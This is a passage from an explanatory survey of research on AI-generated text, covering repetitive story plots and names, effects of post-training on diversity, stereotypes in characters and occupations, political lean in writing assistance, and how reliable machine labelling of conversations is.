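Schaeffer and colleagues also found that describing the replies as two clusters, river and weaver, overstates how common the weaver is. They had a language model label what each reply compared time to. Of 750 replies from 15 mostly newer models, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver. Of 2,150 replies collected for the original study, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% a weaver. The rest used many rarer images. Replies about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics they tried.

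People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so even 80% might be close to the rate among human writers. Neither study has human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from online workers but suspected that AI had written most of them.

### Why the stories are alike

Rettberg and Wigers suggest that GPT-4o-mini's plot comes from its training data, which probably includes self-published novels and summaries of Hallmark's American television romances. Filters that remove violent or sexual text may have made the stories even milder.

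In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tested a simple version of the training-data explanation. They collected 20,000 stories from small, recent models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI, using five bare requests such as "Write a story". At least one of eleven words appears in 88.3% of the stories. A lighthouse appears in 51.2%, a "keeper" in 48.1%, and someone called Elias in 26.5%.

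If the models reproduced the word frequencies in their training text, these words would be common in that text. The researchers could check this for OLMo 3 because the Allen Institute publishes the model's training data.

| Collection | Uses of "Elias" per million words |
|---|---|
| AI stories | 2,428 |
| Contemporary novels | 2.7 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's web data | 4.0 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's later training data | 52.7 |

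The last row covers *post-training*, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. Even there, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories, about 4%, contain any of the eleven words. The share of such stories rises from 3.0% in the examples the model learns to imitate to 8.0% in the data on preferred answers and 10.9% in the final stage of reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, and leaves the harmless lighthouse keepers. Testing this would require removing those stories and retraining the model.

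Tuning towards preferred answers could also narrow a model's output if the people who rate answers like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked at 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct. The response that an untuned model found more predictable tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness. In their account, tuning changes the probability of a response y as follows:

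new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × exp(quality of y ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and a smaller β lets tuning move the model farther from its original behaviour. If two responses are equally good, tuning changes their relative odds only through the exponent γ. Suppose an untuned model has its heroine return home in 60% of stories and leave for good in 40%, and readers like both endings equally. After tuning, she returns in 77% of stories if γ is 3, and in 94% if γ is 7.

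This could explain the homecomings better than it explains the name Elias. It exaggerates whatever was already most likely, but "Elias" was rare in the web data. Something else, perhaps the examples used early in post-training, would have to make the name likely first. Also, the evidence about raters comes from ordinary assistant tasks, where familiar wording may be more helpful because it is easier to read.

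Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how varied OLMo 3's outputs were at each stage of training. For story prompts, they scored each set of 16 outputs by how many completely different outputs would show the same variety. The score fell from 6.9 before post-training to about 2.6 afterwards.

Training on examples sometimes reduced variety more than preference tuning did. Across 15 tasks, a version trained to imitate worked-out reasoning from two other models lost 62% of its variety at that stage and only 4% more in preference tuning. A version trained on more varied examples lost 38% and then 23%. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly finds that training on examples can make output more or less varied than the text it is supposed to match, depending on the model and the data. How narrow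 the examples are may therefore matter as much as what raters prefer.

Losing some of this variety was probably an improvement, since stories that are incoherent in different ways also raise a diversity score. A machine judge preferred the tuned OLMo models' stories to the untuned model's more than 97% of the time. Thennal D K and Hatzel left the untuned model out of their study because it didn't write coherent stories.

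A lack of detail in the prompts is the easiest explanation to test with the existing studies. A request that says only "Write a story" leaves everything else to the model's defaults, and Rettberg and Wigers ask whether their prompt caused the similarity. But AI stories were still more alike than human ones when Russell and colleagues supplied premises from published stories, and when Thennal D K and Hatzel used prompts from a writing forum. More detailed prompts don't seem to get rid of the tidy plot, though they can presumably get rid of recurring details like the lighthouse.

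### Asking for variety

AI-written stories tend to reuse character names, even though names are the easiest part of a story to vary. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated 44,782 stories with 20 models. With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random had a 7.3% chance of sharing a name. Banning the usual names led the models to repeat a new set of names, many of which no real person seems to have.

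A different method cut the figure to 0.4%. The model writes a story with blanks for the names, then proposes five sets of names and gives each a probability. A program counts the names used in earlier stories and favours the sets whose names have been rare. A user can't do this with a single request, because overuse of a name shows up only across the whole collection.

Zhang and colleagues introduced the method of asking for several answers with probabilities, and found that it made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. The probabilities may not be essential. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that, on other open-ended questions, the method does about as well as, or slightly worse than, simply asking for many answers at once.

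Plots are harder to vary. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed each model all the earlier AI stories for a prompt and told it to write something as different as possible. The results were still much closer to each other than to the human stories. Raising the temperature, which makes output more random, made little difference to preference-tuned models. But their test could miss a moderate improvement, because AI stories could become a good deal more different from one another and still be closer to each other than to anything a person wrote.

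Schaeffer and colleagues found moderately more variety in metaphors when they told models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid whatever most language models would say. Among the replies that a machine coder could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could be due to chance.

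Users can therefore get a somewhat more unusual story by asking for one, but those who just ask for a bedtime story get the typical kind.

### Is a formulaic genre the fairer comparison?

People also write the same story over and over. Rettberg and Wigers note that GPT-4o-mini's American plot closely resembles that of a Hallmark film without the romance. They cite a New York Times analysis of 424 Hallmark films, in which 40% of the protagonists return to the small town where they grew up.

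Hallmark is in some ways a better baseline than anthologies. Like a model, it is a single producer with a house style, while an anthology collects authors whom an editor may have chosen for being different. Comparing a model with thousands of writers would almost certainly show that the model repeats itself more, even if it repeats itself no more than one human source would.

But Hallmark's viewers have chosen that kind of story, and they can change the channel. Someone who asks a chatbot for a Norwegian story hasn't chosen a genre, and switching to another company's chatbot may not help much because the models are similar. The variety of many human authors is the right comparison for judging what happens to fiction if models write a large share of it.

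GPT-4o-mini looks repetitive even compared with Hallmark, since most of the model's 50 American stories follow the homecoming plot. But Hallmark's writers can find out what the company has already filmed, while the model wrote each story without seeing the others. None of these studies includes a closer comparison, such as 50 stories that one prolific author wrote from the same one-line request.

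## How do models portray people, places and public issues?

In most of GPT-4o-mini's American stories, a woman returns home and saves her town. To judge how the model portrays women, a researcher would also need to know how often the main character is a woman, what work she does, which words describe her, and whether the town recovers because of her or someone else.

### Roles, words and single changes

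One method is to record what each character does and count the roles by group. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), by Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, looks at who helps whom in American stories that models wrote from prompts that don't specify anyone's identity. Characters called Maria and Ahmed struggle with language barriers, and Priya has to adjust to American work culture. In many such stories, a more powerful character presented as kind or diligent helps the struggling one and gets the credit.

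Any one of these stories is plausible. To test for a pattern, a coder could adapt Gerbner's risk ratio and divide the number of characters in a group who receive help by the number who give it. If 40 characters with Latino names receive help and 8 give it, the ratio is 5. Comparing this with the ratio for characters with English names would show whether 5 is unusual.

Another method looks for the words that set a group apart. *Marked Personas* (2023) introduced it under the name *marked words*. In linguistics, the unmarked category is the one people leave unsaid, which is why "woman doctor" is a more usual phrase than "man doctor". A model describes people from a marked group, such as Black women, and people from an unmarked one, such as white men. A program then finds the words that are significantly more common in the first set. A simple test for this is:

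z = ln(rate in set A ÷ rate in set B) ÷ √(1/a + 1/b)

Here a and b are the word's counts in the two sets. Suppose "determined" occurs 60 times in 100,000 words about Black women and 20 times in 100,000 words about white men. The ratio is 3, its logarithm is 1.10, and z is about 4.3, well above the usual threshold of 1.96. If the counts were 3 and 1, the ratio would still be 3, but z would be only 0.95. The method cannot detect a cliché that the model applies equally to everyone.

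Researchers also code agency, which is how far a text shows someone acting and achieving things. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Wan and colleagues on recommendation letters written by ChatGPT and another model, Alpaca. The letters often called women kind or great to work with, and men experts or standouts in their industry. Besides such descriptions, a coder has to record whose choices change the outcome, because a story can repeatedly call a nurse an expert and still leave each decision to the surgeon.

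Finally, researchers can change one detail of a prompt and keep the rest the same. *Who is feared and who is protected?* gives a model the same scenario in several languages, with the migrant as a woman in one version and a man in the other. It then classifies the responses by whether the migrant is feared, feels fear, or is defended against being portrayed as a threat. A word count could miss these distinctions because all three kinds of text might use the word "fear" equally often. With enough repetitions, researchers can attribute differences between the two versions to the changed detail. But this design can't show whom the model would write about if the prompt didn't specify.

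### Compliments and absences

Stereotypes can appear in words that aren't insulting. *Marked Personas* applied its method to 450 stories, 30 for each of 15 combinations of gender and ethnicity. The words that marked stories about women of colour included "determined", "dreams" and "worked hard", and "martial arts" marked stories about Asian people. Apart from explicit labels, only neutral words such as "town" and "shop" stood out in stories about the unmarked groups.

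Calling the same people determined in story after story implies that hardship is normal for them and that effort is the remedy, even though most people would take the word as a compliment. *Laissez-Faire Harms* makes a similar point about stories about Priya. Asian workers in America do face barriers to promotion, but the stories make the individual responsible for overcoming them.

Models can also portray a group's members as alike without insulting them. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (2024) reports the pattern in its title and cites psychological research in which seeing a group as more varied reduces prejudice against it.

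It is harder to count what models leave out. In *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund found that models writing in Swedish and English often treat dominant identities as the default. *Who is feared and who is protected?* cites work showing that models under-represent "Global Majority" (broadly, non-Western) nationalities and cast them in subordinate roles.

Age is a clearer example because it is already a number. *Exploring the occupational biases and stereotypes of Chinese large language models* has at least 2,748 usable ages for each model it tested, taken from descriptions of people in various occupations. The average age was between 35 and 40 for every model. Ages varied least for the model Xinghuo, with a standard deviation of 7.2 years. If these ages follow a bell curve, fewer than one in 300 of the workers Xinghuo described would be over 60. The averages match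 the mature stage of a career, as the study notes, but someone reading many such descriptions would rarely come across an older worker.

### How fully models draw their characters

Portrayal in fiction also includes how an author builds a character. In *CASPER in the Machine*, Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026) take eight pairs of opposites from the literary scholar Baruch Hochman and have a language model choose one side of each pair for a story's protagonist.

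| Pair | What the coder decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stylised or natural | Is the character an exaggerated type or a lifelike person? | AI characters more often stylised |
| Coherent or incoherent | Do actions, speech and inner life fit together? | Both groups overwhelmingly coherent |
| Whole or fragmentary | Is there enough detail for a complete personality? | Both overwhelmingly whole |
| Literal or symbolic | Does the character also stand for an idea? | AI characters more often symbolic |
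| Complex or simple | Are there conflicting traits and motives? | Both mostly complex |
| Transparent or opaque | Can the reader see thoughts and motives? | Both overwhelmingly transparent |
| Dynamic or static | Does the character change? | AI characters more often dynamic |
| Closed or open | Does the ending settle the character's fate? | Most AI characters closed, most human ones open |

Brei and colleagues compared AI stories with 200 human stories from the Reddit forum r/shortstories, 50 each from domestic fiction, romance, science fiction or fantasy, and suspense. They used only posts from the past year, because the models were unlikely to have trained on them, and screened out probable AI writing. A Llama model inferred a writing prompt from each story, and eight models, all now old, wrote new stories from these prompts. The seven open models wrote three stories per prompt and GPT-4o-mini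 wrote one, for a total of 4,400 stories.

The typical AI protagonist is therefore a recognisable type who learns something and whose story ends neatly. This fits StoryScope's finding that human stories have more loose ends. But the models, unlike the Reddit authors, were told to write "a complete short story", and the word "complete" may have encouraged them to settle the character's fate. Genre matters too, since only 59% of the AI protagonists in science fiction and fantasy had a settled fate.

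Brei and colleagues also report that only 3% of the prompts led to AI stories that all got the same label for closure, and they suggest that models take few cues about closure from the prompt. That figure almost certainly pools stories from different models, because three independent stories with two possible labels would all match at least 25% of the time by chance.

The labels involve a lot of judgement. When expert annotators labelled 100 test stories, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.56, about the same as Gerbner's coders reached on social class.

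### Women at work in 79,500 stories

Chen and colleagues' own study examined the gender of characters in stories written by AI models. They asked ten models to write the opening of a story whose main character has a given occupation, and to include the character's full name. Each model wrote 75 openings for each of 106 occupations, in separate sessions, for a total of 79,500 across all models. A program inferred each character's gender from the name and was right for 98.8% of a sample of 3,000. The models, which include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.2, date from 2024 and early 2025.

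In 35 of the occupations, at least 80% of the characters were women, and in only five were at least 80% men. Men make up 47.3% of the US workforce in the median occupation, but the median share of male characters was below 20% for every model. Chen and colleagues also used a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each occupation seemed. The median rating, converted to a percentage, was 56.5% male.

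The models may have added women everywhere without changing which jobs seem most feminine. To check, Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations by their share of men and compared the rankings with *Kendall's tau*:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Tau is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. For all ten models, tau was higher when the model's ranking was compared with the human ratings (0.65 on average) than with the workforce figures (0.56). The phrase "same stereotypes" in the study's title is based on this result. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because, ignoring ties, a model orders two occupations the same way as the ratings about 82% of the time and the same way as the workforce figures about 78% of the time. Some of the gap may also arise because the official statistics combine jobs that people rated separately,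 such as writer and author.

Different tests can give different results for the same stereotype. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, gave four earlier models ambiguous sentences and asked whom a pronoun referred to. The models were three to six times more likely to choose an occupation that fits the stereotype for the person's gender. In a sentence like "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", such a model would usually take "she" to be the nurse. The same model could still make most of the doctors in its fiction women.

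Chen and colleagues suspect that the surplus of women comes from post-training. Their evidence is that men make up 82% of the protagonists generated by GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model that had no post-training. The comparison is weak because GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size, age and training text. Testing one model before and after post-training, as Karouzos and colleagues did for story variety, would be more convincing.

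### How many of the lawyers should be women?

Whether 80% is too many depends on what the right number is. For example, Chen and colleagues list lawyers among the jobs that models often make female-dominated. About 40% of US lawyers are women. For 75 stories about a lawyer, the possible standards give these numbers.

| Standard | Women among 75 fictional lawyers |
|---|---|
| Match the US workforce | 30 |
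| Treat men and women equally | 37 or 38 |
| Match human writing, using GPT-2 XL's overall average as a rough guide | 13 or 14 |
| *What models do when an occupation is female-dominated* | *60 or more* |

A model with 30 women would match the first standard, fall below the second and exceed the third. The choice of standard can therefore reverse a finding of bias, though a model with 60 women would have too many by all three. The figure for human writing is the least certain because it comes from GPT-2 XL, which was trained on many kinds of web pages, and is an average across all the occupations. A count of lawyers in published novels would be better.

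Chen and colleagues defend the comparison with reality because they worry that a surplus of women could misrepresent the workforce and create new stereotypes about which jobs women dominate. Gerbner's research gives this worry some support, since people who watched a lot of television tended to believe its portrayal of crime victims. If readers come to believe from fiction that most lawyers are women, they may underestimate the obstacles women still face in law.

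The argument against matching workforce figures is that they partly reflect those obstacles, so a model that copies them will keep casting men in the jobs that once excluded women. Chen and colleagues themselves acknowledge that showing extra women in traditionally male fields might challenge old stereotypes. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) uses equal representation as its standard instead. It instructs models to write 24 stories about people in an occupation, with equal proportions of ethnicities and of genders within each ethnicity. This is simple for two genders, but the result for ethnicity depends on which groups are listed. With six groups, each gets four stories, even if one is half the population and another is 1%. Splitting one of the six groups in two would raise its combined share from a sixth to two sevenths.

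Human fiction is useful to compare with a model's stories because both are the same kind of text. The comparison shows what the model adds to or removes from the tradition it learned from. But that tradition has also left people out, so matching it is hard to defend as a goal.

The argument for accuracy is strongest for texts that people read as information, such as a careers guide or a training scenario for law students, and weaker for fairy tales. Accurate totals wouldn't be enough for either kind of text, because a collection could include the right number of immigrant engineers and still always show them being rescued by someone else.

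### Writing help on 212 issues

For public issues, the main question is whether a text favours or opposes something. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) studied this in writing assistance, because people ask chatbots for essays and speeches even if they would never give one a political questionnaire.

The researchers began with the opening prompts of 1.77 million conversations from five collections, including WildChat. Filters for language and subject reduced these to about 408,000, from which GPT-4 picked out 32,100 related to politics. A program grouped similar prompts, and the researchers reviewed 396 groups by hand. They removed spam, very toxic requests and groups whose prompts shared only a format, leaving 212 issues, ranging from the legalisation of marijuana to the Yugoslav Wars.

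To get realistic requests, the researchers used GPT-4 to identify 8,700 user prompts that asked for writing help. Four graduate students then replaced the subject of each prompt with a blank, removing words that took a side but keeping spelling mistakes. For example, a request for a "positive poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became a request for a "poeem" about any issue. This produced 3,916 different templates. Each of the 212 issues has a neutral wording ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one, so the full set has 212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 prompts. The experiments used 1,000 of the templates, or 636,000 prompts.

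A Llama model then labelled each response on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals. Its macro-F1 was 0.77 on 500 responses that people had also labelled. Most of its errors were between "only" and "mostly", and it almost never labelled support as opposition.

Each of the ten models had a clear tendency on at least 70% of the neutrally worded issues, where a clear tendency means that at least half of the model's responses on an issue got the same label. GPT-4o-mini had a clear tendency on 180 issues. It was neutral on 69 of these and took a side on the other 111. Some of those sides are uncontroversial, but Röttger and colleagues count only 25 issues about crime or hateful ideology, such as domestic violence and fascism, so at least 86 of the 111 are about something else. GPT-4o-mini's most consistently favourable texts included those on reducing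 carbon emissions and on gender-inclusive language, which divides Americans.

Users could usually get the other side by asking for it. GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly favourable texts for 79% of the positively worded issues and mostly unfavourable ones for 93% of the negatively worded issues. It often added an unrequested point for the opposing side. The more favourable a model was by default, the harder it was to get an unfavourable text from it.

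The models also resembled each other. Röttger and colleagues measured this with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares how two models' responses divide among the labels:

divergence = entropy of the two models' average − average of their two entropies

The divergence is 0 when the divisions match and 1 when they don't overlap. No pair of models had an average above 0.03, which Röttger and colleagues call extremely similar. The models were closely matched, but an average of 0.03 still allows differences that a user would notice. For example, if one model is favourable in 60% of its responses and neutral in 40%, and another has the opposite split, the divergence is 0.03.

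China was the clearest exception. DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen-2.5-72B, both from Chinese companies, mostly wrote favourably about China's political system and almost never critically, while the other models were more negative about it.

### How neutral is a neutral prompt?

The wording of the issues probably explains some of these tendencies. Four of the five subjects on which GPT-4o-mini was most reliably neutral are worded as "the ethics of" or "the impact of" something. The five it wrote about most favourably include "helping the homeless" and "environmental sustainability", which already sound like good causes. An essay on the ethics of helping the homeless might be more balanced.

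*Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) tested the effect of wording with prompts about three policy issues and three international conflicts. One set of 2,700 prompts used IssueBench-style templates, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote another 2,700 using real prompts as examples. People judged Claude's prompts about as realistic as actual user prompts and more realistic than the templated ones. The prompts included requests for information, opinions and writing help.

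On a scale from −2 to +2, GPT 5.4 mini's responses to neutral templates averaged 0.48 from the midpoint, compared with 0.07 for neutral prompts written by Claude. When the prompts asked for information on climate change, the model's lean toward urgent action was 1.63 with templates and 0.39 without. The template used the phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which presupposes that a response is needed. Climate change and the war in Ukraine account for 85% of the difference between the two methods, so templates are more misleading on some subjects than others.

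Chalkidis wrote new phrases for these six topics, so the result doesn't show that IssueBench exaggerates by the same amount. The other set may also err in the opposite direction, because Claude had instructions to make the neutral prompts even-handed, and a question about what solution both sides could accept invites a balanced answer. Real prompts would be the best test, but the public logs contain too few for most combinations of topic, task and opinion.

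The same problem affects the newest large adaptation of IssueBench. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) combined 107 policy proposals with 77 templates in Swedish before Sweden's September 2026 election, and collected 146,350 usable responses from six models. The table shows the number of proposals for which at least half of a model's responses to the neutral version were balanced, or supported the proposal without reservation.

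| Model | Mostly balanced | Mostly unreserved support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 22 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 |

No model mostly opposed any proposal. That would be strange if the prompts were neutral, since some proposals have conflicting aims, such as adding a third legal gender and repealing the Gender Recognition Act. But Bruinsma and colleagues' example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", and a model that follows this instruction will write in favour. Much of the variation in the table may therefore reflect how literally each model interprets such requests.

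Comparisons between models on the same proposal are more informative because the wording is identical. Bruinsma and colleagues score each text from +2 (wholly in favour) through 0 (balanced) to −2 (wholly against). On a third legal gender, 11 of Grok's texts were wholly in favour, one mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against. Grok's average was −0.46, compared with +0.83 for the other models. Grok was also more favourable to requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, averaging +1.22 compared with −0.03 for the others. The six models were thus less alike than the ten in IssueBench seemed to be. The labels still need checking because the planned comparison with human coders was unfinished.

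### Neutral compared with what?

To tell whether a model's lean on an issue is partisan, researchers have to compare it with the positions of parties or voters. Röttger and colleagues found votes from self-described Democrats and Republicans on 20 of the issues they studied on iSideWith, a political quiz website. For each issue, they subtracted the share of opponents from the share of supporters, and did the same for the models' texts. The models differed from Democrats by 0.27 on average and from Republicans by 0.77. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly split at −0.04, while the models leaned against it at about −0.5. The quiz's users chose to take part, and 20 issues are a small sample of American politics.

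In Sweden, all six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Every party's position is −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a model that was balanced on every proposal would still seem closest to the party with the fewest strong answers. This bias matters most for GPT, which was balanced on most proposals.

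*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) measures how often American answers from ChatGPT and Copilot represent each political side, and compares the results with three other baselines: media consumption, pre-election polls and the 2020 election results. If a party has 45% in the polls but its supporters' preferred outlets have 35% of the audience, a model that gives the party 40% of the mentions under-represents it relative to the polls and over-represents it relative to media consumption.

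*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) instead has human raters evaluate five models' answers to 200 prompts. The prompts are drawn from Reddit posts, cover 20 issues, and range from strongly for to strongly against. An answer counts as neutral if approval is balanced between the sides. This can detect bias that counting arguments misses, since an essay with three points for each side may still make one side look foolish. But the standard changes with the raters. An answer on gender recognition that both sides accept in Sweden might not satisfy both sides in the United States.

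Researchers also disagree about the word "bias". Chalkidis writes of a model's "stance" instead, arguing that contested political positions are matters for debate rather than distortions. Röttger and colleagues keep the word but say that some biases are desirable, because almost nobody wants a model to be balanced about racism. People who agree on that can still disagree about whether a model should be balanced about climate policy, and sampling more essays won't resolve that disagreement.

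## Can the coding be trusted?

Bruinsma and colleagues published their counts of Swedish political essays before they had finished comparing the machine coder's labels with human ones. They can still finish the comparison because they have the essays. Researchers who study private conversations often have only the labels, so they can't make this comparison.

### Questions about conversations nobody could read

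In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026), Anthropic describes a pilot in which three outside groups studied conversations with Claude. The groups came from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each group had about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance the user wanted, and Claude answered them for every conversation. The researchers received categories and counts but never saw a conversation.

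Anthropic's researchers revise such questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Instead, they tested their questions on the public WildChat logs, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. Some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude data, which Anthropic attributes to WildChat's larger share of casual and creative use.

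Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions. Staff read every cluster description before releasing it, which is presumably how they noticed the problem. Wrong but plausible descriptions would have been much harder to catch.

Anthropic also wrote guidance for the groups on how such labels go wrong. One problem is questions that force an answer. If 30 conversations in 1,000 contain a fault, asking "What did the assistant do wrong?" without allowing the answer "nothing" will produce 1,000 faults. Anthropic recommends allowing that answer, or first using a separate classifier to pick out the problem conversations.

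Labels can also exaggerate. Legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", agreeing with a user "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer without hedging "overconfidence". This is partly deliberate, since the prompt for describing clusters encourages Claude to name harmful behaviour clearly so that safety staff don't miss it. Claude also tends to name a problem when asked about harms, even a minor one. The description then emphasises the most worrying conversations in a cluster, which can make the cluster sound worse than its typical conversation.

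Finally, the size of a cluster is a poor measure of how common something is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. The tool may split one behaviour into several clusters if Claude describes it in several ways, and it merges clusters that are too small to release. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic. Anthropic therefore recommends fixed categories for measuring rates, and clusters for seeing what each category contains. Its July 2026 study roughly follows this advice, using a fixed list of values.

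These problems could affect the groups' early findings. The Stanford group found that more than half of conversations involved people delegating consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Even an email to a colleague affects someone else, so the result depends heavily on what Claude counted as consequential. The Oxford group found that Claude's warmth was correlated with positive feelings in users. That may be true, but Claude judged both, and a cheerful tone on one side could have influenced its label for the other.

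METR did a better check by asking Claude how long programming tasks would have taken without AI and comparing its estimates with developers' actual times from an earlier study. The two were correlated, but a correlation can't show whether the estimates are all too high by the same factor. If every estimate were twice the actual time, the estimated time savings would be far too large even though the correlation would be perfect.

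### What the published checks measure

Researchers usually test a machine coder by comparing its labels with people's. The simplest measure is the percentage of labels that match, but this can be very misleading for rare labels. Suppose two coders each find "national security" in 2 of 100 replies, but never in the same reply. Their labels match on 96% of the replies, even though they never agree on where the value appears.

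*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two coders who each gave the label to 2% of replies at random would agree 96.08% of the time. With observed agreement of 96%, kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or about −0.02, which is no better than chance. *Krippendorff's alpha* is one minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement, and it works for any number of coders. It has the same form as the coefficient that Gerbner's team used, but it is a different statistic from Cronbach's alpha, which the team used to defend the Violence Index.

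The table collects the main checks, including two from earlier sections.

| Study and material | Result | What it shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues: topics of 19,476 synthetic chats | 94% correct (5% by guessing) | The tool can sort clear topics | Accuracy on messier, real chats |
| Tamkin and colleagues: summaries of 200 real conversations | 96% accurate | Summaries are usually faithful | Accuracy of judgements about Claude's behaviour |
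| Tamkin and colleagues: 5,904 cluster assignments | About 3% misplaced | Most conversations fit their cluster | Whether another run would give the same clusters |
| Tamkin and colleagues: harm ratings of 200 conversations | Rank correlation 0.84 | Claude and people rank harm similarly | Whether they draw the line in the same place |
| Huang and colleagues: Claude's values in 80 conversations | 98.8% acceptable | Reviewers rarely objected to the labels | Which labels they would have chosen themselves |
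| Huang and colleagues: users' values and response types in the same number of conversations | 93.8% and 90.0% acceptable | These labels are less reliable | How often two reviewers would agree |
| Huang and colleagues: subjectivity of 90 conversations | 97.8% on the right side, 94.4% at the exact level | The filter follows its scale | Whether the scale finds conversations about values |
| Anthropic's July 2026 study, as reported by The Decoder: 800 conversations translated into eight languages | Some language bias still possible | Whether labels change when only the language does | Whether the labels are right in any language |
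| Russell and colleagues: 240 answers about 12 stories | Average kappa 0.84 | The model's answers are close to people's | Accuracy on each of the 304 questions |
| Russell and colleagues: five repeated runs | Alpha 0.90 | The model agrees with itself | Whether its answers are right |
| Röttger and colleagues: stance of 500 texts | Macro-F1 0.77 | The coder rarely confuses support with opposition | Accuracy on fine differences |
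| Li and colleagues: values in debate speeches | 74% confirmed | Most of the labels have some support | Which values the coder missed |

The 98.8% for *Values in the Wild* is the easiest figure to misread, because the test was easier to pass than a comparison with labels reviewers had written from scratch. Huang and colleagues showed reviewers the machine coder's labels and reasoning, then asked whether the labels covered the values the reviewers would have named and read neither too much nor too little into the reply. For example, a reviewer could accept either "clarity" or "clear communication" for the same reply, though the choice affects which value looks common.

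The figure corresponds to 79 of 80 conversations, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 93% to almost 100%. Users had submitted these conversations as feedback, so they may not be typical. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test whether the six reviewers agreed with each other. In Li and colleagues' debate study, human reviewers confirmed only 74% of a machine's value labels. The two tests differ in many ways, but some of the gap may come from how lenient the reviewers were.

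Reviewers found it hardest to judge whether Claude's support for a user's values was mild or strong. They also noticed that the machine coder applied "strong support" too often when a user had asked for persuasive writing, such as a social media post. The study's figure of 28.2% for strong support is therefore probably too high. The main text understates the accuracy of the subjectivity filter. It reports 94% accuracy for telling subjective from objective conversations, but the appendix reports 97.8% for that task and 94.4% for choosing the exact level on the four-level scale.

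Tamkin and colleagues' tests mostly concern what a conversation was about. Anthropic warns that the tests did not cover questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, and that nobody should cite the published accuracy figures in support of such labels. Whether a reply was warm, cautious or honest is a question about the model's behaviour. The harm ratings come closest to a test of judgement, but safety tools had flagged half of those 200 conversations. A high correlation is easier to get from a sample with many clear cases at both ends of the scale.

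StoryScope's kappa of 0.84 is the average of 0.91 for one annotator and 0.77 for the other. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.74 with each other, so the model agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but with 240 answers for 304 questions, some questions were never checked. The kappas may also be too high. The model matched the annotators' answers 85.8% of the time on average, so a kappa of 0.84 implies chance agreement of only about 11%. On a yes-or-no question, two coders guessing at the same rates would agree at least half the time. The 11% probably comes from pooling answers to many questions. If chance agreement within each question averaged a third, the model's kappa would be about 0.79 and the annotators' about 0.65.

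Measured accuracy also depends on the choice of test cases. Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, used a program to decide whether a writing prompt was relevant to a narrative feature, such as the narrator's point of view, and then checked 420 of its decisions by hand. The program was right in all 140 cases where it found little similarity between prompt and feature, in 84% of those where it found a lot, and in only 62% of those near the cutoff between relevant and irrelevant. Its overall accuracy was 82%, but that figure would have been higher if more of the test cases had been easy.

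### False alarms and rare labels

A coder that is right almost every time can still be badly wrong about how often something rare occurs. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the coder finds, and *specificity* is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves unlabelled. Suppose that 1% of replies express dominance, and that the coder has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. In 10,000 replies, it would correctly label 90 of the 100 that express dominance and wrongly label 198 of the other 9,900. The measured rate would be 2.9%, almost three times the true rate.

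| | Express dominance | Don't express it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder applies the label | 90 | 198 | 288 |
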